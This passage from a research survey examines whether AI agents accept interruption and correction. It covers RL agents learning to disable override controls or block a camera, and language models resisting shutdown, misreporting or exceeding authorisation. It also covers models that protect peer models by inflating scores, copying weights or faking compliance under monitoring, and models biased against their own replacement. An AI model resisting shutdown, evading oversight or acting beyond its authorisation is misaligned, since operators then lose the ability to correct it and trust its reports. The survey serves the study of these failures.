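Q-learning meets this definition, but ordinary Sarsa does not. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8, or 1 at every step, for a total of 2. The second option leads to a state where interruptions occur at least half the time, which lowers its value to at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and chooses 0.9 a step, while Q-learning still learns that the second option is better. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by drawing the next action in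 its update from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Which next action an algorithm uses in its update is a better guide to whether it ignores overrides.

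### Which action the algorithm records

Q-learning ignores overrides only if it records the action the agent executed instead of the one it proposed. Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents in the off-switch environment for a million steps. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but only after they changed the program to record executed actions. If Q-learning recorded every override in the yard as an attempt at the shortcut, it would value the shortcut at 7 and the walk straight there at 6, and the robot would learn to disable the control.

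*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, found that training with a safety filter worked best when the agent was penalized each time the filter changed its action. It recommended recording the executed action only when using off-policy methods. The penalty may improve performance, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid overrides.

An agent may avoid interventions in ways that defeat the purpose of its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that a supervisor stops if it descends too fast near the ground. When training rewarded the lander only for avoiding these stops, it learned to stay away from the ground altogether. It landed successfully when training also kept it close to an earlier policy that contained some knowledge of the task.

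An agent can also learn to seek overrides. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), a guardian takes over when the agent learning to drive does something dangerous. Unless training limits how often the guardian takes over, the agent can earn a high reward by always driving dangerously so that the guardian drives for it.

### Language-model agents trained on completed tasks

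Developers often train language-model agents by reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks, commonly using PPO or GRPO, which are policy-gradient methods like A2C. Leike and colleagues write that such methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. This suggests that training with overrides could teach a language-model agent to disable them, though this is an inference from much simpler agents.

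Training with GRPO could teach the robot to disable the control its supervisor uses to redirect it. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the robot makes four trips and disables the control on two of them, earning 8 each time. On the other two it walks straight to the shortcut, earning 9 on one and 3 on the other, when the supervisor sends it round. The average is 7, so the trips where it disabled the control each score 1 above average, while the other two score 1 below on average. Training therefore makes disabling more likely. A coding agent rewarded only for released fixes could learn to bypass an approval step in the same way if, during training, reviewers sometimes blocked its releases and it sometimes found another route.

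Leaving the overridden step out of training probably wouldn't prevent the agent from learning to disable the control. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that a fully overridden step contributes nothing to a policy-gradient update, while the other steps contribute as usual. The earlier decision to disable the control would still get credit for the completed task, so the agent would resemble Empirical Sarsa.

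The results for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, are a reason to be cautious about this inference. Langlois and Everitt tested it with a supervisor who favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. It averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for evolution strategies. REINFORCE matched neither the algorithms that ignore overrides nor the one that maximises reward, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

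Some theoretical work on language models points the other way. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) applies the modified-action model to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and proves that the resulting policy disregards modifications to its actions. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) extends the argument to standard reinforcement learning, including PPO. But its theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for the task without modifications, and A2C's behaviour in the off-switch environment shows that this assumption can fail when overrides happen during training. The paper's experiments also use suggestions in a conversation, which a model can decline, rather than forced changes to its actions.

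*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), the closest recent test, gave language models a text version of the gridworlds without explaining the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score in the off-switch environment. But its reasoning showed that it walked straight into the interruption square because it mistook the square for an object to collect, so the score wasn't evidence that the model accepted being interrupted.

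Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models with GRPO, but only in four other environments. In one, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, and the models learned to use it when the supervisor was absent. This shows that training can teach a model to exploit gaps in supervision, but it doesn't show that training teaches a model to create them. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without overrides, and then give each copy a way to disable the override. Some agents in Biyani and colleagues' study cited unfinished work when they declined an authorised request, but shutdown tests on models that are already trained can't isolate the effect of training.

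Experiments with a camera come closer to showing an agent that learns to remove supervision. In *MONA* (2025), an agent in a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to block the camera and collect extra reward. A reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), found this behaviour in 91.5% of cases. The original experiments mostly used value iteration, which ignores overrides for the same reason as Q-learning. The agent could still learn to block the camera because the camera is part of the environment, whereas an override changes the agent's actions. An algorithm that ignores overrides may therefore still teach an agent to interfere with other kinds of supervision.

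MONA gives each action credit only for its short-term results, plus a reward from an overseer who judges its long-term consequences. In the reproduction, this reduced the rate of camera blocking to zero. With a horizon of one step, the delivery robot would get no credit for the shortcut when it disabled the control, so whether it learned to disable the control would depend on the overseer's approval. If the overseer approved whatever led to the highest reward, the robot would again learn to disable the control.

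## Restrictions that agents place on themselves

An agent can restrict its own later actions. A driver in the game of Chicken can make the other driver swerve by throwing out the steering wheel, and an agent can remove a tempting option so that it doesn't have to resist it. An operator might hope that an agent willing to limit itself will also accept limits from other people, but whether that hope is reasonable depends on why the agent restricted itself and whether it can undo the restriction.

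### Four ways an agent can bind itself

Suppose the coding agent wants the payments team to trust that it won't release a fix before they have reviewed it. It could delete its own deployment key. It would then need another key to release the fix, so the deletion gives the team little assurance if the agent can issue itself a new one.

It could instead attach a penalty to releasing early. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for testing language-model agents, includes one in which each player posts a deposit of 2 before cooperating and loses it for breaking the agreement. A player can still break the agreement, and one that would gain 3 by doing so comes out 1 ahead after losing the deposit.

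An agent could restrict itself by signing a contract, accepting limits in return for something from the other party. It could also record a plan and check each step against it, but the plan binds the agent only if it can't edit or ignore the record.

| Form | What holds the agent to it | Can the agent undo it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an action | The action is no longer available | Only if it can restore the action |
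| Attaching a penalty | Breaking the limit lowers its payoff | Not if someone else holds the deposit, but it can forfeit the deposit and go ahead |
| Signing a contract | A program, a court or the partner's response | Not if a program enforces the terms; otherwise it can break them |
| Recording a plan | A check on each step | Yes, unless a separate program keeps the record and makes the check |

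An agent's promise restricts its later actions only if the agent has some means of keeping it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. They gave models 293 requests for things like reminders and callbacks. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes made the promise without calling it. A coding agent with no memory between sessions likewise has no means of keeping a promise to ask before future deployments.

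### Contracts that a program enforces

Language-model agents readily propose and accept binding terms that raise their own payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and neither pays anything if both cooperate.

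In the experiment, each model proposed a contract of this sort, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if they all accepted it. Average payoffs rose from 0.07 without contracts to 0.80 with them, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In most cases, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contracts even more often. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, and the models mostly explained their choices in those terms.

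The models could also let a mediator choose their move, which raised average payoffs to 0.70. This resembles accepting an override, but the models had approved the mediator and knew in advance what it would do in every case, which is rarely true of an operator's overrides.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a longer task, in which two copies of a model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. Each earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. They could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average, the players failed to keep 32% of them, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1%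 for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Before play began, the models could also negotiate a contract that made such payments automatic. They accepted contracts 86% of the time on average across the three types tested. Contracts written as code raised joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, both reached it 79% of the time with these contracts and 61% without any. Both reached it 46% of the time when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each turn. The ordinary-language contracts covered too few squares to get both players across, but the players treated them as sufficient and made fewer of the extra trades they needed.

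On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player therefore often accepted a limit that did not measurably benefit it. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed better terms and settled for balanced ones, which would explain the result without a preference for commitment. They ran each board only once per contract type for five of the six models.

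A contract limits both the agent and its partner, so an agent that accepts a contract doesn't necessarily want its own limit. Tewolde and colleagues mention a theoretical result that players who can only commit to payments separately won't reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Binding itself is worthwhile for an agent in that game because the other player also accepts the contract.

### When breaking the terms pays

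*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol keep to terms that nothing enforces. One model acted as a caterer and another as its customer, and they negotiated prices, deliveries and payments for an eleven-week contract. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. None of the contracts included a clause for unexpected events unless the prompt encouraged it, even when prices and deliveries were highly unpredictable.

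Sajja and colleagues measured the models' compliance in 4,860 games, using 180 contracts they had generated. Against a scripted partner that kept to the contract, the models broke it first in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. As suppliers, Claude broke it first in 41.7% of games, GPT in 28.9% and Gemini in 16.1%. As a customer, GPT broke it first in 90%, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving everything. This earned it an average of 366, compared with 344 for a scripted customer that complied.

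The breaches remained common when the contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'.

The prompt had told the models to maximise their utility, so breaking a contract was partly a way of following instructions. When the prompt forbade them to break the contract first or said that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and their utility usually fell too. A sentence from the person running the models influenced them more than the contract did. But the models hadn't negotiated these contracts themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well they keep to terms they have negotiated.

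In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent planned privately, announced its action and then acted, with no penalty for breaking its word. Across about 126,000 observations, the same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort anyone made, but broke it 61.9% of the time in a game where one player had to bear a loss for the group. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word 98.6% of the time in a game about going to a crowded bar.

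In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. In those cases, the agent never intended to do what it announced, so it wasn't binding itself and then giving in to temptation. A breach can also benefit the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off than if they had kept their word.

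In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned promises to nine models instead of letting them choose their own. The models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so.

### A record that holds an agent to its plan

A written plan might help an agent keep to a limit over a long task. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent that stores its plan in an external record. Ordinary code, not the language model, maintains the record, and the part of the agent that acts consults it. When Arjmandi removed the record, the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0% to 100%. A plan counted as abandoned if the agent neither took the planned action nor acted on the planned target.

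This result comes from three runs per condition in a single game, and only two of the three runs without the record produced a measurement. The comparison is also indirect, because an agent without a record has no plan to abandon. The software instead worked out what the full system would have planned and measured the agent's departures from that plan, without showing it to the agent. The agent did not complete a level in any of the project's 52 valid runs, so there is no evidence that following the plan helped.

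The study does suggest that an agent's persistence can come from the software around the model. An agent that can replan with almost no effort has little reason to keep an earlier plan, so a self-imposed limit may last only as long as something keeps returning the agent to it. Returning an agent to its earlier plan also makes mistakes last longer. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), which examines agents that settle on an interpretation of a problem too early, advises against routinely prompting agents to commit because doing so can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

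### Why binding oneself conflicts with staying correctable

The more firmly an agent binds itself, the less its operator can correct it. An agent might promise never to break an agreement, even under orders. If the operator then tells it to shut down and shutting down would break the agreement, it has to refuse, which violates the most basic condition of corrigibility. But if the operator can override the promise, the other party can trust the agent no more than it trusts the operator.

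Suppose a purchasing agent agrees to pay a supplier 100 for parts that will take the supplier 60 to make. The parts are worth 150 to the agent's company, but in 20% of deals the agent orders the wrong ones, which are worth nothing. If the agent pays whatever its operator says, the company gains an average of

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

If the operator can cancel payment, and does so only when the agent has ordered the wrong parts, the company's average gain rises to 0.8 × 50 = 40. The supplier still expects to receive 80 on average, so it takes the order. The company does better here with a correctable agent, even though the agent's promise to pay is less reliable.

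The supplier will refuse the deal if it expects to be paid less than 60% of the time. An operator known for cancelling half of all payments would therefore get no deals, and the company would do better with an agent that no one could stop from paying. The conflict is strongest when the other party distrusts the operator.

Agents could try to build trust by showing each other their source code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that someone may change the code after the inspection. A correctable agent will always have this weakness, because its operator has to be able to change its code.

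### Escrow, short commitments and exceptions set by law

One proposed solution is escrow, in which the purchasing agent gives the 100 to a simple program that pays the supplier on delivery. Only the money is out of the operator's control, so the operator can still correct the agent or shut it down. But the company still loses the 100 if the agent ordered the wrong parts. A simple program can also only act on conditions it can check, such as whether a parcel has arrived, and it can't enforce a promise about conduct, such as not releasing software before a review.

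Escrowed deposits can also give the agent a new reason to resist correction. Given its options and a utility of −20 if the operator catches it, the coding agent would accept up to about a 15% chance of discovery to keep its deploy tool. Suppose it has also posted a deposit worth 3, which it loses if it doesn't release a fix. Its options are now worth 7.3 with the tool and 1 without it, so it would accept a chance of discovery of up to 6.3/27.3, or about 23%. Returning the deposit whenever the operator intervenes would remove this extra incentive, but the deposit would then no longer protect the other party against the operator's intervention.

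Another proposal is to let the agent make only very short commitments that no one can interrupt, such as completing a purchase. The operator would have to wait a few seconds before correcting the agent. This works when both sides deliver what they owe in a single exchange, but not for an eleven-week catering contract in which the customer gains by withholding the last payment. The parties could divide the contract into weekly exchanges to limit what either can lose, but some work has no value until it is finished.

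An agent could also obey its operator unless an order was illegal, which would let other parties rely on promises that the law protects. But laws differ between countries, and an operator might deceive the agent about which country it was in. This arrangement would also give lawmakers power over every such agent, which is dangerous under an authoritarian government.

The agreement could also require everyone who signed it to consent to any override. A supplier that profits from the agent's mistake could then block the correction. A court could settle such disputes, but someone would have to decide who can correct the court, especially if it also relied on AI.

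The cleanest solution is for the company to bind itself and leave the agent correctable. If the company signs an enforceable contract, the operator can still stop a payment, but the company is liable to the supplier, so the supplier doesn't need the agent to disobey anyone. This requires a court or other institution that can enforce the contract, so it won't help parties who want AI agents to make agreements precisely because they have no such institution.

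### Willingness to bind oneself and willingness to be bound

An agent can bind itself and resist other people's restrictions for the same reason. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse an agent whose goal is to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, the agent makes binding commitments when it can, because people plan better if they know how it will behave. It usually leaves a pause button working, because a pause removes its help only temporarily. But for most settings of the model, it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help.

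The contract experiments give little reason to expect a closer connection in language models. The agents had helped write the limits they accepted and usually got something in return, whereas an operator who withdraws a tool may offer nothing. Sajja and colleagues' results even point the other way, since the models often broke contracts but mostly complied when the prompt forbade this.

An agent's willingness to bind itself is therefore weak evidence that it is willing to be bound by others, and a commitment to ignore future orders is evidence against it. What the agent gives up matters more than how readily it does so. *The Veto Variable* describes the task of alignment as ensuring that an agent loses little by accepting a human veto and a lot by evading it. A coding agent that gave up its access to the operator's settings, without a partner offering anything in return, would make evasion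 harder for itself. This would be better evidence than a signed contract, particularly if the agent couldn't restore the access and had to forgo some reward to give it up.

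## What language-model agents do when told to shut down

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of how language models respond to an order to shut down. The trials covered thirteen models from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

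Schlatter and colleagues gave each model a list of simple maths problems to solve and a command for requesting the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut down the computer. It could make the request anyway and leave the list unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. The researchers counted a trial as resistance only if the model answered later problems, so a failed attempt to interfere did not count.

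According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of trials when the prompt gave no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

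Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. Developers use this prompt to configure a model, and it comes before the user's first message and is supposed to carry more authority. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96–98%) despite an explicit instruction not to. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of trials (20.9–26.1%) with the instruction in the system prompt. A one-week replication published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, found resistance in about 15% of 100 trials (8–22%).

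*The Law of Stop* concludes that a model treats even the firmest instruction as only one more consideration to weigh. But a single instruction in the user's message was enough to end GPT-5's resistance to shutdown.

Models also resisted shutdown outside the maths task. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that was supposed to patrol a room. After seeing a person press the dog's shutdown button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

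### Clarifying which instruction comes first

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the maths task and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to find out why it resisted shutdown. They used a stricter measure of compliance, which required the model to request the next problem immediately. Submitting its answers early counted as a failure, although doing so does not stop a shutdown. They ran 1,000 trials of each version.

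| Instruction and timing | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a notice arrives | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else; keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown; the notice arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 trials in the last three versions. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 trials, so its true rate of non-compliance in this environment is probably below 0.3%.

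When Gemini failed to comply despite the simple instruction, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore blame ambiguous instructions, since the user had asked for both the answers and the shutdown without making clear which mattered more.

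However, the clarified wording made two changes at once, giving shutdown priority and explaining how to comply. The researchers added the explanation because Gemini sometimes issued no command, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. They also tried Schlatter and colleagues' clarified prompts in the same environment, and these worked less well than the researchers' own wording. Giving shutdown priority may therefore not be enough if it is unclear how to comply. Testing each change separately would settle this.

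The clarified wording also prevents resistance in the original environment, under the original measure. BlueDot's replication adapted the wording for o4-mini and found no resistance in 100 trials.

### Resistance by misunderstanding

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future agents would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The models' task could not cause significant harm. The results come from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. Finally, Google DeepMind's wording eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested.

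The point about Grok 4 holds when the user's message tells models to allow shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly as often as Grok 4. Real operators may not think to include the instruction, or may put it in the system prompt, where it worked less well. It matters more that the task was harmless, because a model that sees no danger in finishing some arithmetic might respond quite differently to a warning that its work is about to hurt someone.

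The main reply to the ambiguity explanation is that a system that resists shutdown because it misunderstood its instructions is still resisting shutdown. Palisade's researchers, quoted in Futurism, warn that AI models "will often face conflicting instructions" in the real world. One commenter on the Google DeepMind analysis argues that the models followed exactly the reasoning that makes shutdown avoidance worrying, since they had a goal that shutdown would have prevented them from reaching. Explicit instructions overrode that reasoning this time, but developers can't write an instruction against every undesirable action that would help with a task.

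Google DeepMind's researchers partly accept this. They see the results as evidence of accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intended harm, rather than of a model pursuing its own aims. The distinction makes no difference to an operator trying to stop an agent, but it affects the remedy, because a better prompt can fix a misunderstanding but might not restrain an agent that has its own reasons to keep running.

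### Later models and requests they can verify

Results from 2025 are a poor guide to current models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on an earlier test in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. The best recent evidence on requests to stop comes from Biyani and colleagues, who ran 63,000 tests on seven later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They inserted six different shutdown requests at various points in 150 recorded tasks and conversations, split equally among software bug fixes, command-line tasks, and real developers' sessions with coding agents.

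The agents could check whether a request carried their operator's signature. Overall, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during bug fixes, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without a trusted operator or signature. The table gives non-compliance rates, with 95% confidence intervals for the smaller set.

| Model | Command line, unsigned | Command line, signed | Bug fixes, unsigned | Bug fixes, signed |
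|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% (42.3–52.7) | 11.7% | 8.7% (5.3–12.3) | 0.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% (24.4–33.8) | 3.9% | 11.0% (8.0–14.3) | 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% (17.3–29.3) | 0.0% | 3.7% (1.3–6.3) | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% (4.7–10.0) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% (4.3–9.3) | 8.5% | 16.0% (11.7–20.7) | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% (2.0–6.4) | 1.1% | 6.7% (4.3–9.0) | 0.6% |
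| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% (1.7–6.0) | 0.3% | 0.3% (0.0–1.0) | 0.0% |

Some caution about unsigned requests is reasonable. When Biyani and colleagues planted a shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. Qwen and Fable 5 were also among the models most likely to ignore genuine unsigned requests, so some of their non-compliance looks like distrust of the source. But in 77% of the unsigned cases where an agent didn't comply, it carried on with the task without postponing or refusing, so the operator got no explanation.

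Doubts about authority can't explain every failure to comply. In developers' sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Kimi, for example, verified one request and then postponed stopping because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Not all non-compliant replies amount to resistance, though. In 18.5% of those that the researchers classified by reason, the agent agreed to stop and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose "postpone" instead of "stop".

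These rates are not directly comparable with Schlatter and colleagues' because Biyani and colleagues asked agents to stop but gave them no shutdown mechanism to interfere with and no way to prevent the operator from asking. However, the developers' sessions in Biyani and colleagues' study look more like ordinary use than most tests do. Two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for these sessions and 0.81 for transcripts from real use, compared with 0.95 for the bug fixes and 0.98 for the command-line tasks.

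### Models that protect other models

In the maths task, a model that resists shutdown also gets to finish its work. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by threatening a different model with shutdown. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a model at a fictional company had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts told the model about past interactions with its peer but never suggested protecting it.

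All eight models tested sometimes protected a peer model by inflating its scores, interfering with its shutdown, copying its weights elsewhere, or pretending to comply when they expected monitoring. In 99.7% of trials with a peer it had worked well with, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown. Models protected uncooperative peers too, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused work that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling it unethical, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown.

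Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when a peer was present, in 31% of trials on average compared with 1% when it was alone.

Many earlier tests used prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind research from March 2026 found that removing such language reduced scheming and sabotage for self-preservation to almost nothing. Song, who led the study of peers, said her team's prompts contained no such language. The goal of finishing the assigned task can't explain her team's results either, since a model had to do that task badly to save its peer.

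But the prompts included another cue, the history between the two models. A model trained on many stories about loyal colleagues might continue this one in the same way, and the researchers list role-playing and patterns in training data among the possible causes. They also suggest that safety training might have taught models too broad an idea of harm, which would fit Haiku's open objections. In a related test without a shutdown, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude models mislabelled another model's ethical refusals more often when the correct label would train future models not to refuse. Claude may therefore act to protect another model's behaviour as well as its survival.

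### Telling the explanations apart

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that the same action can have many motives. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds that conflicting instructions or misunderstandings can produce behaviour that looks like defiance. To tell two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect the agent's behaviour if one were true but not if the other were.

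| Explanations | Change that separates them | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task or self-preservation | Request shutdown after the task is finished | Full compliance from the three models tested |
| Unclear authority or finishing the task | Let the agent verify the request | Far less non-compliance in most cases, but some agents continue after verifying |
| Self-preservation or caution about replacing any system | Ask the same model to decide as the system in use and as an outsider | The model's role often changes its decision |
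| Self-preservation or a wider aversion to shutting models down | Threaten another model instead | Models protect peers too |
| The goal in the prompt or a habit from training | Change the training and keep the prompt the same | No direct test of shutdown |

The best-supported explanation for resisting shutdown is that agents are trying to finish their task. Models complied when they had nothing left to do, even without an instruction to comply, though an agent in that position also loses no useful options by shutting down. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, non-compliance during bug fixes rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end, when agents more often said they were almost done. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when agents were told that the task had been cancelled and their changes would not be used. That message removes the reason to finish,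 but unlike the others, it also doesn't explicitly order the agent to terminate.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, two of which involved an approaching shutdown of a training run or a computer. The models took shortcuts, such as bypassing shutdown controls, in 5.1% of all trials. Stressing that success was critical did not change the rate, and adding existential framing lowered it by 0.5 percentage points. Blocking the official way to finish the task, however, raised it from 4 to 37 in 210 trials. These figures combine all seven tasks, so they are better evidence about shortcuts in general than about shutdown. They still suggest that models respond more to what an action achieves than to how dramatic the situation sounds.

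Self-preservation has weaker support, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. In the Palisade team's early tests, models resisted more often when warned that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Models didn't resist in the Google DeepMind test with a similar threat, but they were also told clearly that shutdown took priority. The two results are compatible if models have a mild preference for continuing to run that a clear instruction can override. The models in the early tests may also have been role-playing, since the team suspected that they recognised the situation as fictional.

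In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. Most models reversed their recommendation in more than 40% of scenarios, opposing the switch as the system in use and favouring it as the replacement. The reversal rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

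A reversal can come from bias in either role. When the models answered as neutral outsiders, their decisions generally matched the replacement's more closely, which suggests that the system in use was the biased one. But when the improvement was small, outsiders often favoured keeping the old system too. In those cases, the model may simply have favoured whichever system it was playing. A low reversal rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted replacement by models with lower scores.

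Instructions and framing also affected the results. Telling one Qwen model to accept replacement lowered its reversal rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered it to 67.9%. In a version of the same model trained to reason at length, the instruction lowered the rate from 33.2% to 3.2%. Some of this improvement may reflect awareness of the test, because telling the reasoning model that this was an evaluation also lowered its rate, to 19.7%.

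Habits from training are the hardest explanation to test because they could produce any of the others. Reinforcement learning that rewards only finished answers could teach a model to treat interruptions as obstacles, and the prompt would then supply only the task. The Qwen comparison shows that training for longer reasoning need not make a model more protective of itself, but it doesn't measure whether the model persists with a task. An experimenter could train two copies of a model, rewarding one only for finishing problems and the other both for finishing problems and for stopping on request. The experimenter could then give both copies the maths task, with no instruction about shutdown in the prompt, and see whether only the first resists.

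## What language-model agents do when access or permission is limited

An agent that loses access to a tool, or permission to use it, keeps working and may run into the same limit many times before finishing its task. Experimenters test whether agents accept such limits by leaving an unauthorised action possible and counting how often agents take it.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

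Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised, and built 286 test tasks from them. In their example, a user asks which of her emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes some. Across four models and three harnesses, agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one configuration of GLM 5.3.

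Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each offered a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Each task also had an authorised solution, so agents didn't have to take the shortcut. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding any limit.

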